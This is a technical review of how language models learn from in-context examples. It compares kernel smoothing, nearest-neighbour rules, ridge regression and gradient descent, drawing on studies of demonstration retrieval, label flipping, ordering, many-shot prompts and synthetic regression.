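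TabICL normally predicts a new row's label by passing the row's vector through a small feed-forward network. The modified system, KernelICL, instead compares that vector with the vectors of the labelled rows and averages their labels, with weights set by a Gaussian, dot-product or nearest-neighbour kernel. Transformers ordinarily treat labelled and new rows differently, so even identical rows would get different vectors. KernelICL therefore processes the labelled rows a second time as if they were new, which makes the distances between the vectors meaningful.

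The researchers fine-tuned the system on synthetic tables and tested it on 55 real datasets with two labels each. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy of TabICL the same way but kept a feed-forward network at the end.

| Final step | Mean accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Original TabICL, single model | 83.05 |
| Fine-tuned feed-forward control | 82.91 |
| Dot-product kernel | 82.88 |
| Gaussian kernel | 82.87 |
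| Nearest-neighbour rule, k chosen for each dataset | 82.79 |
| Nearest-neighbour rule, k = 5 | 81.28 |

Requiring a weighted average lowered accuracy by at most 0.12 percentage points relative to the control, provided the bandwidth or k suited the dataset. Limiting the average to five neighbours lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points. Uniform weights, which ignore the query, gave about 70 per cent accuracy, so weighting by similarity added roughly 13 points.

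The most accurate versions spread their weight over many labelled rows. Miftachov and colleagues measured this spread with perplexity, which here means the number of rows that would give the same spread if all were weighted equally. For the Gaussian kernel, perplexity averaged 28.6 per cent of the labelled rows, equivalent to 2,860 rows in a table of 10,000. Every weight is visible, but nobody could check that many rows by hand.

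The five-neighbour version makes individual predictions easier to inspect. In one example, the system wrongly predicts diabetes for a 67-year-old woman with a glucose reading of 194. The three neighbours shown all have diabetes, with readings of 190, 197 and 195. Two are younger than she is, at 39 and 55, which might lead a doctor to question the comparison.

The learned features determine which patients count as neighbours. On the same diabetes data, five-neighbour KernelICL was right 75.3 per cent of the time, against 68.8 per cent for the same rule on the raw measurements, a difference of ten people in a test set of only 154. Its neighbours were about half as far from the query in glucose, after scaling for overall distance, but further away in insulin and skin thickness. Medical research identifies glucose as a primary risk factor. In a synthetic test with two useful features and 18 irrelevant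 ones, kernels on the raw inputs lost much of their accuracy, while KernelICL still separated the classes cleanly.

KernelICL shows that a smoother is accurate enough to be the last step of a strong in-context learner, at least for choices between two labels. It does not show that the whole system generalises by resemblance, because the transformer has already used the labels when it produces the query's vector. If the earlier layers fitted a rule to the labelled rows and placed each row according to the rule's output, rows with the same predicted label would lie close together, and averaging their labels would give the rule's prediction.

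## Choosing demonstrations that resemble the question

A rough test of smoothing over the prompt does not require access to a model's internal vectors. If a model averages the labels of its demonstrations, it should answer better when they lie closer to the query. Engineers also had a practical reason to try this, because a model's accuracy can depend on which demonstrations it is given. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 five random sets of demonstrations for SST-2, and its accuracy ranged from 86.9 to 95.8 per cent.

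Their alternative starts from a large collection of labelled examples. A sentence encoder, separate from the language model, turns each example's input into a vector. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and a program finds the k examples with the closest vectors. The program puts those examples and their labels in a chosen order, adds the query at the end and sends the text to the model. This method changes only the prompt, unlike kNN-LM, which mixes neighbours into the output probabilities.

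In a preliminary test on 100 factual questions, GPT-3 answered 46 per cent correctly with the ten examples closest to each question as demonstrations, and 31 per cent with the ten farthest.

### GPT-3 against a vote among the neighbours

Liu and colleagues also measured how well the retrieved labels predict the answers without GPT-3. For film reviews they took a majority vote among the neighbours, and for the other tasks they copied the label of the closest example. This baseline is a nearest-neighbour rule, so GPT-3's lead over it is an estimate of how much of GPT-3's performance smoothing over the same neighbours does not explain.

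| Task | GPT-3, random demonstrations | Vote or copy, no GPT-3 | GPT-3, retrieved demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB), general encoder | 88.0 | 50.2 | 92.0 |
| Film reviews, encoder tuned on sentiment | 88.0 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| Describing a table (ToTTo) | 28.4 | 14.1 | 40.3 |
| Natural Questions | 28.6 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Web Questions | 41.0 | 23.9 | 47.7 |
| TriviaQA | 59.2 | 26.2 | 57.5 |

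The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for ToTTo, where they measure overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. The last four rows use the general encoder.

On film reviews, the gap between the vote and GPT-3 was 42 points with the general encoder. Tuning the encoder on the labels of SST-2 shrank it to one point. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from the general encoder's feature space, which did not group reviews by opinion, rather than from the limits of voting. But the tuned encoder had learned sentiment from about 67,000 labelled reviews, and the vote mostly repeated its classifications, so a small gap does not show that GPT-3 smooths. A large gap may only mean that the encoder and GPT-3 measure similarity differently.

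The gap on factual questions has another source, since copying an answer works only if a stored question has the same answer. This was true for about a quarter of the questions in each set. GPT-3 got 28.6 per cent of Natural Questions right with random demonstrations, which would rarely contain the answer, so much of its accuracy came from pretraining. Retrieval added 11 points. On TriviaQA, retrieval with the general encoder scored slightly lower than random demonstrations, while retrieval with an encoder tuned to compare sentences raised the score to 62.4.

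### Learning which examples help

Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, trained their similarity measure on the language model's behaviour. For each training example, they found 50 candidates with similar outputs using BM25, a standard score for shared words. They used each candidate as the only demonstration in a prompt and recorded the probability that GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights) gave to the correct output. The five candidates that produced the highest probabilities became positive examples, and the five that produced the lowest became negative ones.

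They then trained two encoders, one for queries and one for demonstrations, so that the dot product of their vectors is high for helpful pairs. Like the attention kernel, this similarity need not be symmetric. At test time, the program fills the prompt with the highest-scoring demonstrations and puts the best one last, next to the query.

In each task, GPT-Neo translates English into formal notation. For BREAK, it splits a question into steps, and for MTOP and SMCalFlow, it turns spoken-style commands into nested queries or programs. The table gives the percentage of its outputs that were correct.

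| How the demonstrations were chosen | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| General sentence encoder | 21.6 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| Shared words (BM25) | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| Retriever trained on overlap between outputs | 25.7 | 57.0 | 51.4 |
| Retriever trained on helpfulness to GPT-Neo | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |

The same retriever gave the best results when larger models (GPT-J, GPT-3 and Codex) generated the outputs. For the query "Give the code of the airport with the least flights", it retrieved a question about the code of the city with the most students, which requires nearly the same steps. The retriever trained on overlapping outputs retrieved a question about the destination with the fewest flights, which is on the same topic but does not require finding a code.

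Rubin and colleagues found that 10 per cent of GPT-Neo's outputs on BREAK, 25 per cent on MTOP and 60 per cent on SMCalFlow were exact copies of an output in the prompt. Given the accuracies they report, copies account for about 18, 30 and 69 per cent of the correct outputs. A rule that returns one stored output whole could have produced only these copied outputs.

They then masked the names and other words taken from the query and compared structures instead. About three quarters of the correct outputs on BREAK, and over 90 per cent on the other two tasks, had a structure already in the prompt. Accuracy fell to between 14 and 24 per cent when GPT-Neo produced a new structure. Most of the successes look like a pattern from the prompt with new words filled in. This is more than averaging labels, but it still depends heavily on close examples. On BREAK, GPT-Neo copied mostly from the highest-ranked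 demonstrations, as a smoother would, but those were also nearest the end of the prompt, so position could explain the preference.

### Why closer demonstrations might help

On the kernel account, retrieving demonstrations similar to the query acts like narrowing the bandwidth. Suppose the doubling example has ten stored pairs, from (1, 2) to (10, 20), and the prompt has room for four, which the model weights equally. The correct answer for the query 3.2 is 6.4. If the prompt contains the inputs 1, 5, 8 and 10, the average label is 12. If it contains the four nearest inputs, the average is 7. Retrieval reduces the bias, which is the systematic error from averaging the labels of distant inputs. Least squares gives 6.4 with either prompt, so a model that had learned the rule would gain nothing from retrieval.

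However, a gain from retrieval is weak evidence for smoothing, because similar examples could also help by containing the answer, showing the format and possible labels, or clarifying the task. Two questions in Liu and colleagues' paper illustrate the difference between containing the answer and clarifying the task. For the question of which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan are modelled on, one retrieved demonstration was almost the same question with the answer "The Persian style of architecture", so the prompt contained the answer. For the question of where the Dewey decimal system came from, the retrieved demonstrations were about where other things came from, and their answers were mostly people, such as Archimedes. This clarified what kind of answer was needed, and GPT-3 answered "Melvil Dewey", who appeared in none of those demonstrations, instead of naming a library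 as it did with random ones.

The copying baseline and the counts of repeated outputs measure how often the prompt contains the answer. A stricter test would replace every demonstration that contains the answer with one that doesn't but is equally close to the query.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) altered one part of randomly chosen demonstrations at a time to isolate the effects of format and labels. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the models compared. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. The drop was at most 2 points with the channel method, which instead measures how probable the input is after each possible label. Neither change tests whether it matters that each input has its correct label,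 which is what a smoother depends on most.

### Random labels and near neighbours

If a task has two labels and the demonstrations are labelled at random, the labels contain no information about the query. A smoother whose weights do not depend on the labels would then be right half the time, whatever its kernel. If every label were wrong, a smoother that was accurate with correct labels would fall below chance.

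Min and colleagues tested random labels and all-wrong labels on six models, from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3, using up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases. With every label wrong, GPT-J kept 97 per cent of its improvement from demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks but lost nearly 10 points on classification. A smoother over the prompt's labels therefore cannot fully explain the models' accuracy. The models must have learned much of the relation between inputs and labels in pretraining, and the demonstrations helped them apply it.

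Randomly chosen demonstrations are seldom close to the query, and *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found that closeness affects how much random labels hurt performance. When GPT-J classified reviews of products and businesses, random labels made little difference with randomly chosen demonstrations, but did significantly more harm when the demonstrations were the query's nearest neighbours.

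A more extreme version of the experiment includes the query itself among the demonstrations, with a correct or an incorrect label. GPT-J repeated that label 90.8 per cent of the time when it was correct and 73.9 per cent when it was incorrect. For the larger GPT-NeoX, the figures were 94.2 and 81.7 per cent. This copying is expected if the model acts like a smoother with a narrow bandwidth, since an identical example should outweigh all the others, but not if demonstrations only identify the task.

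Both results fit a smoother that has one extra stored example representing the model's judgement from pretraining. Suppose this example has a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.9 for "positive", and the prompt contains one demonstration labelled "negative". If the demonstration is distant and has a weight of 0.1, the probability of "positive" is 0.9/1.1 = 0.82. If it is close and has a weight of 5, the probability falls to 0.9/6 = 0.15. The start token in D'Angelo and colleagues' circuit has a similar role, but its label is spread evenly over the vocabulary. The extra example would instead have to contain a good guess about the query, and the smoother does not explain where that guess comes from.

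Lyu and colleagues used their finding to build demonstrations without any labelled data. They searched a large text collection for sentences similar to the query, took the sentences next to those so that the demonstrations would not be too similar to the query, and attached random labels. To discourage copying, they used "good" and "bad" as labels in the prompt when the possible answers were "great" and "terrible". On SST-2, with the channel method, GPT-J was right 66.3 per cent of the time without demonstrations, 82.6 per cent with these and 88.8 per cent with correctly labelled training examples. The randomly labelled demonstrations therefore gave about 72 per cent of the improvement that correctly labelled examples gave. When they used the nearest sentences themselves and the original label words, accuracy was only 67.8 per cent.

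### Flipped labels and model size

Swapping the labels in the demonstrations makes the prompt contradict what a model learned in pretraining. Wei and colleagues (2023) did this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, using 16 demonstrations per label and scoring the answers against the original labels. A model with 90 per cent accuracy would drop to 10 per cent if it followed the flipped demonstrations perfectly, and stay at 90 per cent if it ignored them.

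Small models changed little when all the labels were flipped. The GPT-3 models fell to about chance, but not below it. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, and the best result for Google's PaLM was 31 per cent. The largest models therefore came close to the reversal that a smoother predicts, but none reversed completely.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Renaming the labels doesn't affect a smoother, and it had little effect on the largest models, but small models lost much of their accuracy. On RTE, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM performed at about chance with the new labels, and only the 540-billion-parameter version did well.

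Both experiments suggest that larger models rely more on the demonstrations' labels, but neither shows how the models use them. A model that fitted a rule to the demonstrations would also follow flipped labels and work equally well with labels such as "foo" and "bar". The increase with model size counts against one interpretation of the random-label results, that in-context learning never uses the pairing of inputs and labels.

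Further training can have the opposite effect. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is training on tasks phrased as instructions. It did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in the smallest version. But even with every label in the demonstrations flipped, Flan-PaLM never fell below chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens both learning from the demonstrations and reliance on the ordinary meanings of words, but that it strengthens this reliance more.

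Longer prompts do not remove the conflict. Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, filled the context of LLaMa and Falcon models with demonstrations and still usually found significantly worse performance with flipped labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone still performed very poorly when "Yes" and "No" were swapped, and that fine-tuning worked much better.

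### The order of the demonstrations

The order of the demonstrations should not affect the prediction of a smoother that compares only their content. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the same four SST-2 examples in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021). Some orders gave GPT-2 and smaller GPT-3 models over 85 per cent accuracy, and others left them near 50 per cent.

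No order of demonstrations was good across models. One order that gave 88.7 per cent accuracy with the largest GPT-2 gave 51.6 per cent with the next size down, and the rankings of orders for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05. Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often. Correcting for this raised average accuracy but left large differences between orders.

On some tasks, accuracy varied less in larger models. The largest GPT-3's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on SST-2 but 7.3 points on Subj, a task of separating subjective from objective sentences. These results rule out the explanation that the model only averages over the content of its demonstrations.

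Order seems to matter less when demonstrations are retrieved. Liu and colleagues tried five orders on Natural Questions, and all scored between 41.6 and 42.8. Putting the closest example last worked best there, but putting it first was slightly better on Web Questions and TriviaQA.

### Hundreds or thousands of demonstrations

Early models had room for only a few dozen demonstrations. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tried up to about 2,000, using versions of Llama 2 and other models with longer contexts. One of their tasks was Banking-77, in which a model sorts customers' questions into 77 categories. Choosing demonstrations by BM25 instead of at random raised accuracy on this task by 51.5 points with one demonstration, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. At the longest contexts they tried, choosing at random never lowered accuracy by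 more than 5 points.

Kernel smoothing could explain the decline, because the model's own kernel can pick out the relevant examples in a long prompt, so selecting them beforehand adds little. A simpler explanation is that a single random demonstration has roughly a 1 in 77 chance of showing the correct category, whereas 1,500 demonstrations show each category about 20 times. Retrieval therefore often adds the correct label to a short prompt, but a long prompt already contains it.

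Bertsch and colleagues divided the prompt into blocks and let each demonstration attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block, while the query could still attend to everything. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples recovered 95 per cent of the accuracy of full attention. They conclude that long prompts help mainly because the model can retrieve from more examples, not because it works out a better boundary between categories.

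This is some of the best evidence that models act as smoothers on long prompts. Unlike smoothing, kernel ridge regression requires comparing the demonstrations with one another, so restricting attention between them should hurt it more, unless later layers at the query's position can make up for the loss.

Other results from the same experiments fit a kernel smoother less well. Accuracy was close to zero with blocks of fewer than ten examples, so the demonstrations need some context from one another. Random shuffling changed less than half as many answers with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10, but order still mattered when demonstrations were grouped by label. Grouping 1,169 demonstrations this way lowered accuracy on Clinic-150, another task with many categories, by 25.7 points. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model forms better representations of a demonstration when examples with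 other labels are nearby. If so, the feature space in which the model compares examples depends on their arrangement in the prompt.

Larger models also gain from long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues cite 2024 results from Agarwal and colleagues, who found that Gemini 1.5 improved with many demonstrations on both classification and text generation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B also improved on Clinic-150, but their gains levelled off early and came partly from learning which labels were valid.

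### When the closest examples are not the best

Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, compared ways of choosing demonstrations for two Gemini 1.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets. Choosing examples similar to the query was significantly better than random choice in 5 of 54 comparisons. Choosing a diverse set, by clustering the examples and taking the one nearest the centre of each cluster, was significantly better in 7 comparisons, 6 of them in classification. Chance alone could produce up to about three such results at their significance threshold, so neither method has a reliable advantage with long prompts. Similarity did help when the prompt contained few examples. With 64 examples, even a random set covered over 80 per cent of the range of the data in almost every dataset, by their measure.

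Mixing similar and random demonstrations may still be worthwhile. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) combines a few demonstrations similar to the query with a much larger random set, which the system processes once and reuses for every query. On Gemini Pro and Flash, the paper's two strategies consistently outperformed random selection and matched or beat the best alternative, with as little as a tenth of the computation.

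Demonstrations can also be more useful together than they are individually. If the ten closest examples are near-duplicates, nine of them add little. A question that needs two operations may be better served by one example of each operation. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) cites several selection methods that judge a demonstration by what it adds to the rest of the prompt.

Choosing similar demonstrations can even hurt performance on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, used demonstrations that include worked solutions, known as chains of thought. They ranked the training questions by similarity to the query with a separate encoder, then gave five Llama and Qwen models either the most or the least similar ones. The most similar demonstrations were better on Banking-77, but on geometry, number theory and detective-story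 questions they were consistently worse than the least similar ones or an unselected set.

Chung and colleagues explain that two problems can share a topic but need different methods, so a similar question may come with a misleading solution. They take this as evidence that the models learn from the demonstrations instead of matching patterns. But the encoder compared only the wording of the questions, so the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The models might still give most weight to demonstrations with similar solutions, just as Rubin and colleagues' retriever matched the steps of a question rather than its topic. Averaging the demonstrations' final answers would be useless on most mathematics problems, because the correct answer is rarely among them.

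The same paper compares models that reason at length before answering with models that do not. Adding worked solutions made scores unstable and sometimes lower in non-reasoning models, including Llama 3.3 70B, while QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models mostly improved. Qwen3-14B scored 66.2 per cent on geometry with 16 demonstrations and 73.1 per cent with 128, and its reasoning became about 24 per cent shorter. With its reasoning mode off, it scored 65.8 per cent with the same 128 demonstrations. Part of the benefit of the demonstrations therefore depends on what the model does after reading them, which a single weighted average does not represent.

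On reasoning tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy across five random orders rose as demonstrations were added, whereas in classification it fell. Chung and colleagues then arranged the demonstrations so that their vectors followed a smooth path, and gained up to 5.4 points on a mathematics task with 64 demonstrations. Baek and colleagues had found no effect of order on their reasoning tasks, but they compared average scores for a few ways of sorting, and those averages can be similar even if individual orders give very different scores. The newest models in either study date from 2025, so it is not clear whether the strongest models of late 2026 are as sensitive to order.

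## In-context regression scored against nearest neighbours, ridge regression and gradient descent

Numerical functions are easier to use than film reviews for testing whether a language model smooths over its examples, because researchers do not know which reviews the model treats as similar. An experimenter draws a function at random, shows the model n input-output pairs and asks for the output at a new input. The experimenter can then apply nearest neighbours, ridge regression and other estimators to the same pairs and calculate each one's prediction exactly.

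Comparing individual predictions is a stricter test than comparing error curves, which plot each method's average error against n. Two methods can have the same error and still make different predictions. If the correct answer is 10, for example, answers of 9 and 11 are both off by 1.

### Linear functions of 20 inputs

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained small transformers from scratch on prompts of this kind, with no text. Each function was a weighted sum of 20 input numbers, and both the coefficients and the inputs were drawn from a standard normal distribution. The main model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and trained on 32 million functions. Every test used a new function.

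The squared error is scaled so that always answering zero scores 1. Least squares can identify 20 coefficients exactly from 20 examples, so its error then falls to zero. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. With fewer than 20 examples, its error was also close to that of least squares. Averaging the labels of the three nearest examples was far worse, but nearest neighbours are a weak baseline in 20 dimensions, where the closest of 40 random points is typically about two-thirds as far away as an average one.

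The model was not just recalling a function from training. The closest of 32 million random functions would leave an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 functions also did nearly as well as the main one.

The best evidence against smoothing comes from queries unlike the examples. In an ordinary test with 40 examples, the correct answer lies outside the range of the prompt's labels only about 5 per cent of the time. Doubling the query without changing the examples raises this to more than a quarter. A smoother must be wrong in all of those cases because it averages the labels, but the transformer's error did not increase much.

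Garg and colleagues also fixed the sign of each coordinate across the examples but left the query's signs random, so the query usually fell in a region with no examples. With 40 examples, the model's error rose to 0.004, still far below the three-neighbour rule's error.

When the researchers added noise to the labels, the transformer's error curve had the same peak as that of least squares. With about as many examples as coefficients, least squares fits the noise exactly, and its error rises sharply before falling again. This shared weakness is better evidence that the transformer behaves like least squares than low error would be, since any two good methods can have low error.

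However, the transformer's match with least squares depended on the scale of its training inputs. Tripling all the inputs, including the query, does not change the accuracy of least squares on noiseless data, but it raised the transformer's error with 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.58.

Transformers trained on other kinds of function learned other estimators, so the estimator depended on the training tasks and not on the transformer architecture alone. A model trained on linear functions with only three non-zero coefficients out of 20 reached an error of 0.09 with ten examples. This was close to the 0.08 of Lasso, a regression method whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero, while ordinary least squares would leave an error of about 0.5. On small decision trees, another transformer had an error of 0.12 with 100 examples, compared with 0.31 for the best standard method tested.

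### Comparing predictions one by one

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared a transformer's individual predictions with those of known estimators. The functions to be learned in context had eight inputs, and the main model had 16 layers. For each estimator, they averaged the squared difference between its predictions and the transformer's on the same prompts. They also fitted a linear function to the transformer's predictions and compared its coefficients with the estimator's.

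On noiseless data, the transformer's predictions closely matched those of least squares, and the squared difference was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Ridge regression and a single step of gradient descent matched the transformer noticeably less well. The nearest-neighbour rules, which averaged three labels equally or weighted them by distance, matched it especially poorly.

The agreement held even when there were too few examples to determine the answer. Suppose a linear function has two inputs and the only example is (1, 1) → 2. The coefficients (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit, but they predict 2, 0 and 1 for the query (1, 0). When several sets of coefficients fit equally well, least squares by convention uses the one with the smallest sum of squares, here (1, 1). With fewer than eight examples, the transformer's predictions consistently matched this choice. This suited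 the tasks because the true coefficients were drawn from a distribution centred on zero.

If the labels are noisy, the best method is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the coefficient variance. In the doubling example, a penalty of 1, which is best when the two variances are equal, gives a prediction of 9.33 instead of 10. Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances. In every case, the penalty that best matched the transformer's predictions was also the best penalty for the task.

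The algorithm that best matched the model also depended on the model's depth. On noiseless data, one-layer models were closest to a single step of gradient descent, although the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with at least eight layers matched least squares.

They also looked for intermediate results inside a transformer trained on functions with four inputs. A small network, trained to read quantities from the transformer's internal vectors, could recover the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ from about layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients from about layer 12. A program would calculate them in the same order, but these results do not show that the transformer uses either quantity to produce its answer.

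### One gradient step is a kernel sum

Gradient descent may sound like an alternative to a kernel account, but for linear functions the two are closely related. Take half the total squared error as the loss:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Its gradient is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. If w starts at zero, the gradient is −Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step with learning rate η gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a query x is then

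ŷ = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

This is a sum over the stored examples with the linear kernel K(xᵢ, x) = xᵢ·x and coefficients ηyᵢ, which makes it a kernel machine. It is not a kernel smoother, because the scores can be negative and are not divided by their total. With η = 0.05, the three examples in the doubling problem contribute 0.5, 2 and 4.5 to the answer for 5, giving a total of 7, which is above the largest label, 6.

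The same formula describes linear attention, which is attention without softmax, when the keys are the inputs xᵢ and the values are the labels yᵢ. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) specified weights that make one linear-attention layer perform exactly one gradient step. Training might still lead to different weights, and *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) stresses that a transformer's ability to carry out an algorithm does not show that it learns to do so.

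Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear-attention layer on random linear functions with ten inputs and ten examples per prompt. Its predictions were almost identical to those of a gradient step with the best learning rate. They then corrected for differences in scale and averaged the trained weights with weights constructed to perform a gradient step. The averaged layer had the same loss as the two original layers, which is evidence that the trained layer uses the same mechanism as the constructed one, as well as producing similar outputs.

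The single-layer models in the two studies may differ because their prompts present the data differently. Von Oswald and colleagues put each input and its label in one token, whereas Akyürek and colleagues used separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues also used separate tokens, two layers learned to perform a single gradient step. The first appeared to copy each label alongside its input, and the second took the step.

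### Further steps approach least squares

A second gradient step reduces the errors left by the first. If ŷᵢ is the current prediction for example i, each step adds η Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)xᵢ to w. In the doubling example with η = 0.05, the prediction for 5 is 7 after one step, 9.1 after two and 9.73 after three, approaching the least-squares answer of 10.

Each gradient descent step adds multiples of the stored inputs to the weights, so the prediction always has the form Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x). A step changes each αᵢ by η(yᵢ − ŷᵢ). Gradient descent is therefore one way to calculate the coefficients of the kernel sum, so a debate over whether a transformer "really" uses a kernel or gradient descent is misplaced for these tasks.

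Stopping gradient descent early acts much like a ridge penalty. In the doubling example, one step gives the same answer as ridge regression with a penalty of 6, and two steps match a penalty of about 1.4. With several inputs the match is only approximate, but it may help explain why Akyürek and colleagues' shallower models looked like ridge regression.

Plain gradient descent can also be slow. With the irrelevant second number added to the doubling example, the loss curves about nine times as sharply in one direction as in another. The learning rate must be small enough for the sharply curved direction, which slows progress in the flatter one. With η = 0.05, gradient descent takes 20 steps to reach 9.78.

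Trained transformers with several layers generally did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match two- and five-layer models with GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to even out the curvature. In the example with the irrelevant number, one such transformation with a strength of 0.02 reduces the ratio of curvatures from 9.1 to 2.2.

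*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method instead of gradient descent. Second-order methods need fewer steps because they use the curvature of the loss to decide how far to move in each direction. For linear regression, both kinds of method can lead to the same least-squares predictor, so researchers must compare the intermediate layers as well as the final answer to tell them apart.

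Garg and colleagues' results also show that one step of gradient descent is not enough to match the transformer. Their "averaging" baseline estimates w as the average of the yᵢxᵢ, which is one gradient step from zero with η = 1/n. With 40 examples of a function with 20 inputs, one step would leave an expected error of about 0.34 even at the best learning rate, compared with 0.0006 for the transformer.

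For non-linear functions, a feed-forward network m can transform the inputs before attention. Gradient descent on the transformed inputs then uses the kernel K(x, x′) = m(x)·m(x′). Von Oswald and colleagues trained a small model of this kind on sine waves and found that it closely matched a network whose last layer took one gradient step on the prompt's examples. Training across many tasks shaped the features, and the prompt's examples determined only the coefficients. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) explicitly combines kernels with gradient descent, proposing that transformers classify by "kernel gradient descent".

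### The dispute over pretrained models

These transformers were trained on regression prompts, so training rewarded them for learning regression algorithms. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that language models use similar mechanisms, but expect their findings to explain only part of a more complex process.

Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2023 that GPT models implicitly perform gradient descent when they learn from a prompt. Shen and colleagues questioned this claim in *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) also re-examines it.

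Gradient descent on all the demonstrations at once adds up their contributions, so their order should not matter. Lu and colleagues found that reordering the demonstrations changes performance, which counts against this version and against a smoother over the demonstrations' content. A version that takes a step after each demonstration could depend on order, but it would need to predict which orders work well.

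Researchers who make this claim also need to specify which loss the model reduces, in which feature space, and with what step size. If they can choose all three after seeing the model's answers, almost any improvement from demonstrations could look like gradient descent. The comparison was so precise in the small linear models because the features there are just the input numbers.

### Language models as regressors

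Pretrained language models can do numerical regression too. Garg and colleagues cite early work in which GPT-3 achieved non-trivial accuracy on small tables and on problems with one or two inputs. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) report in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* that *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 could outperform classical methods on certain non-linear functions.

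Akata and colleagues tested three Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, on functions drawn from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process has a kernel, which sets how strongly a function's values at two inputs are correlated, and so how smooth the function tends to be. They used the squared exponential kernel, which produces very smooth functions, and the Matérn ½ kernel, which produces very rough ones, each with two length scales. Each prompt contained up to 49 noisy examples with inputs between 0 and 29.

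They treat the expected error of 1-NN as a reasonable upper bound for a model that just copies the closest label, and the error of Gaussian-process regression as a practical lower bound. They report that Qwen-3's average absolute error was well below the 1-NN reference and generally approached the Gaussian-process one. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest.

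Akata and colleagues conclude that the models do more than recall earlier examples. But the models could approach the lower reference without this being evidence against a kernel account, because the mean prediction of a Gaussian process equals that of kernel ridge regression with the same kernel and a penalty equal to the noise variance.

Other model families did much worse than Qwen-3. Among the Llama models, only the 70-billion-parameter model occasionally had a lower error than 1-NN, and both Mistral models performed very poorly. The Gemma-3 models did better than the Llama and Mistral models. So not all language models of similar size do what Qwen-3 does on these tasks.

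### Why beating one nearest neighbour proves little

The value of the comparison with 1-NN depends on how much of the variation in the labels is noise. Akata and colleagues state a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise. Even if the nearest example has exactly the same input as the query, its label and the target both contain noise, so the variance of the error is 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

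A program that ignores the examples and always answers zero, the mean of the distribution, also has an error variance of 0.002, which comes from the function's own variation and the noise in the target. 1-NN does worse than this constant answer because a real nearest neighbour is always some distance away.

The table gives the expected errors for the stated variances. For normally distributed errors, the mean absolute error is about 0.80 times the square root of the variance. The five-neighbour figure assumes 49 evenly spaced examples and the smoothest kernel as printed in the paper.

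| Method | Variance of error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact knowledge of the function | 0.0010 | 0.025 |
| Average of the five nearest labels | 0.0012 | 0.028 |
| Always answering zero | 0.0020 | 0.036 |
| 1-NN with a neighbour at the same input | 0.0020 | 0.036 |
| 1-NN with a distant, uncorrelated neighbour | 0.0040 | 0.050 |

A model could therefore have a much lower error than 1-NN by answering with a typical label. It could also get close to the lowest possible error by averaging the labels of the five nearest neighbours, which is a form of smoothing. Beating 1-NN under these conditions does not rule out either strategy.

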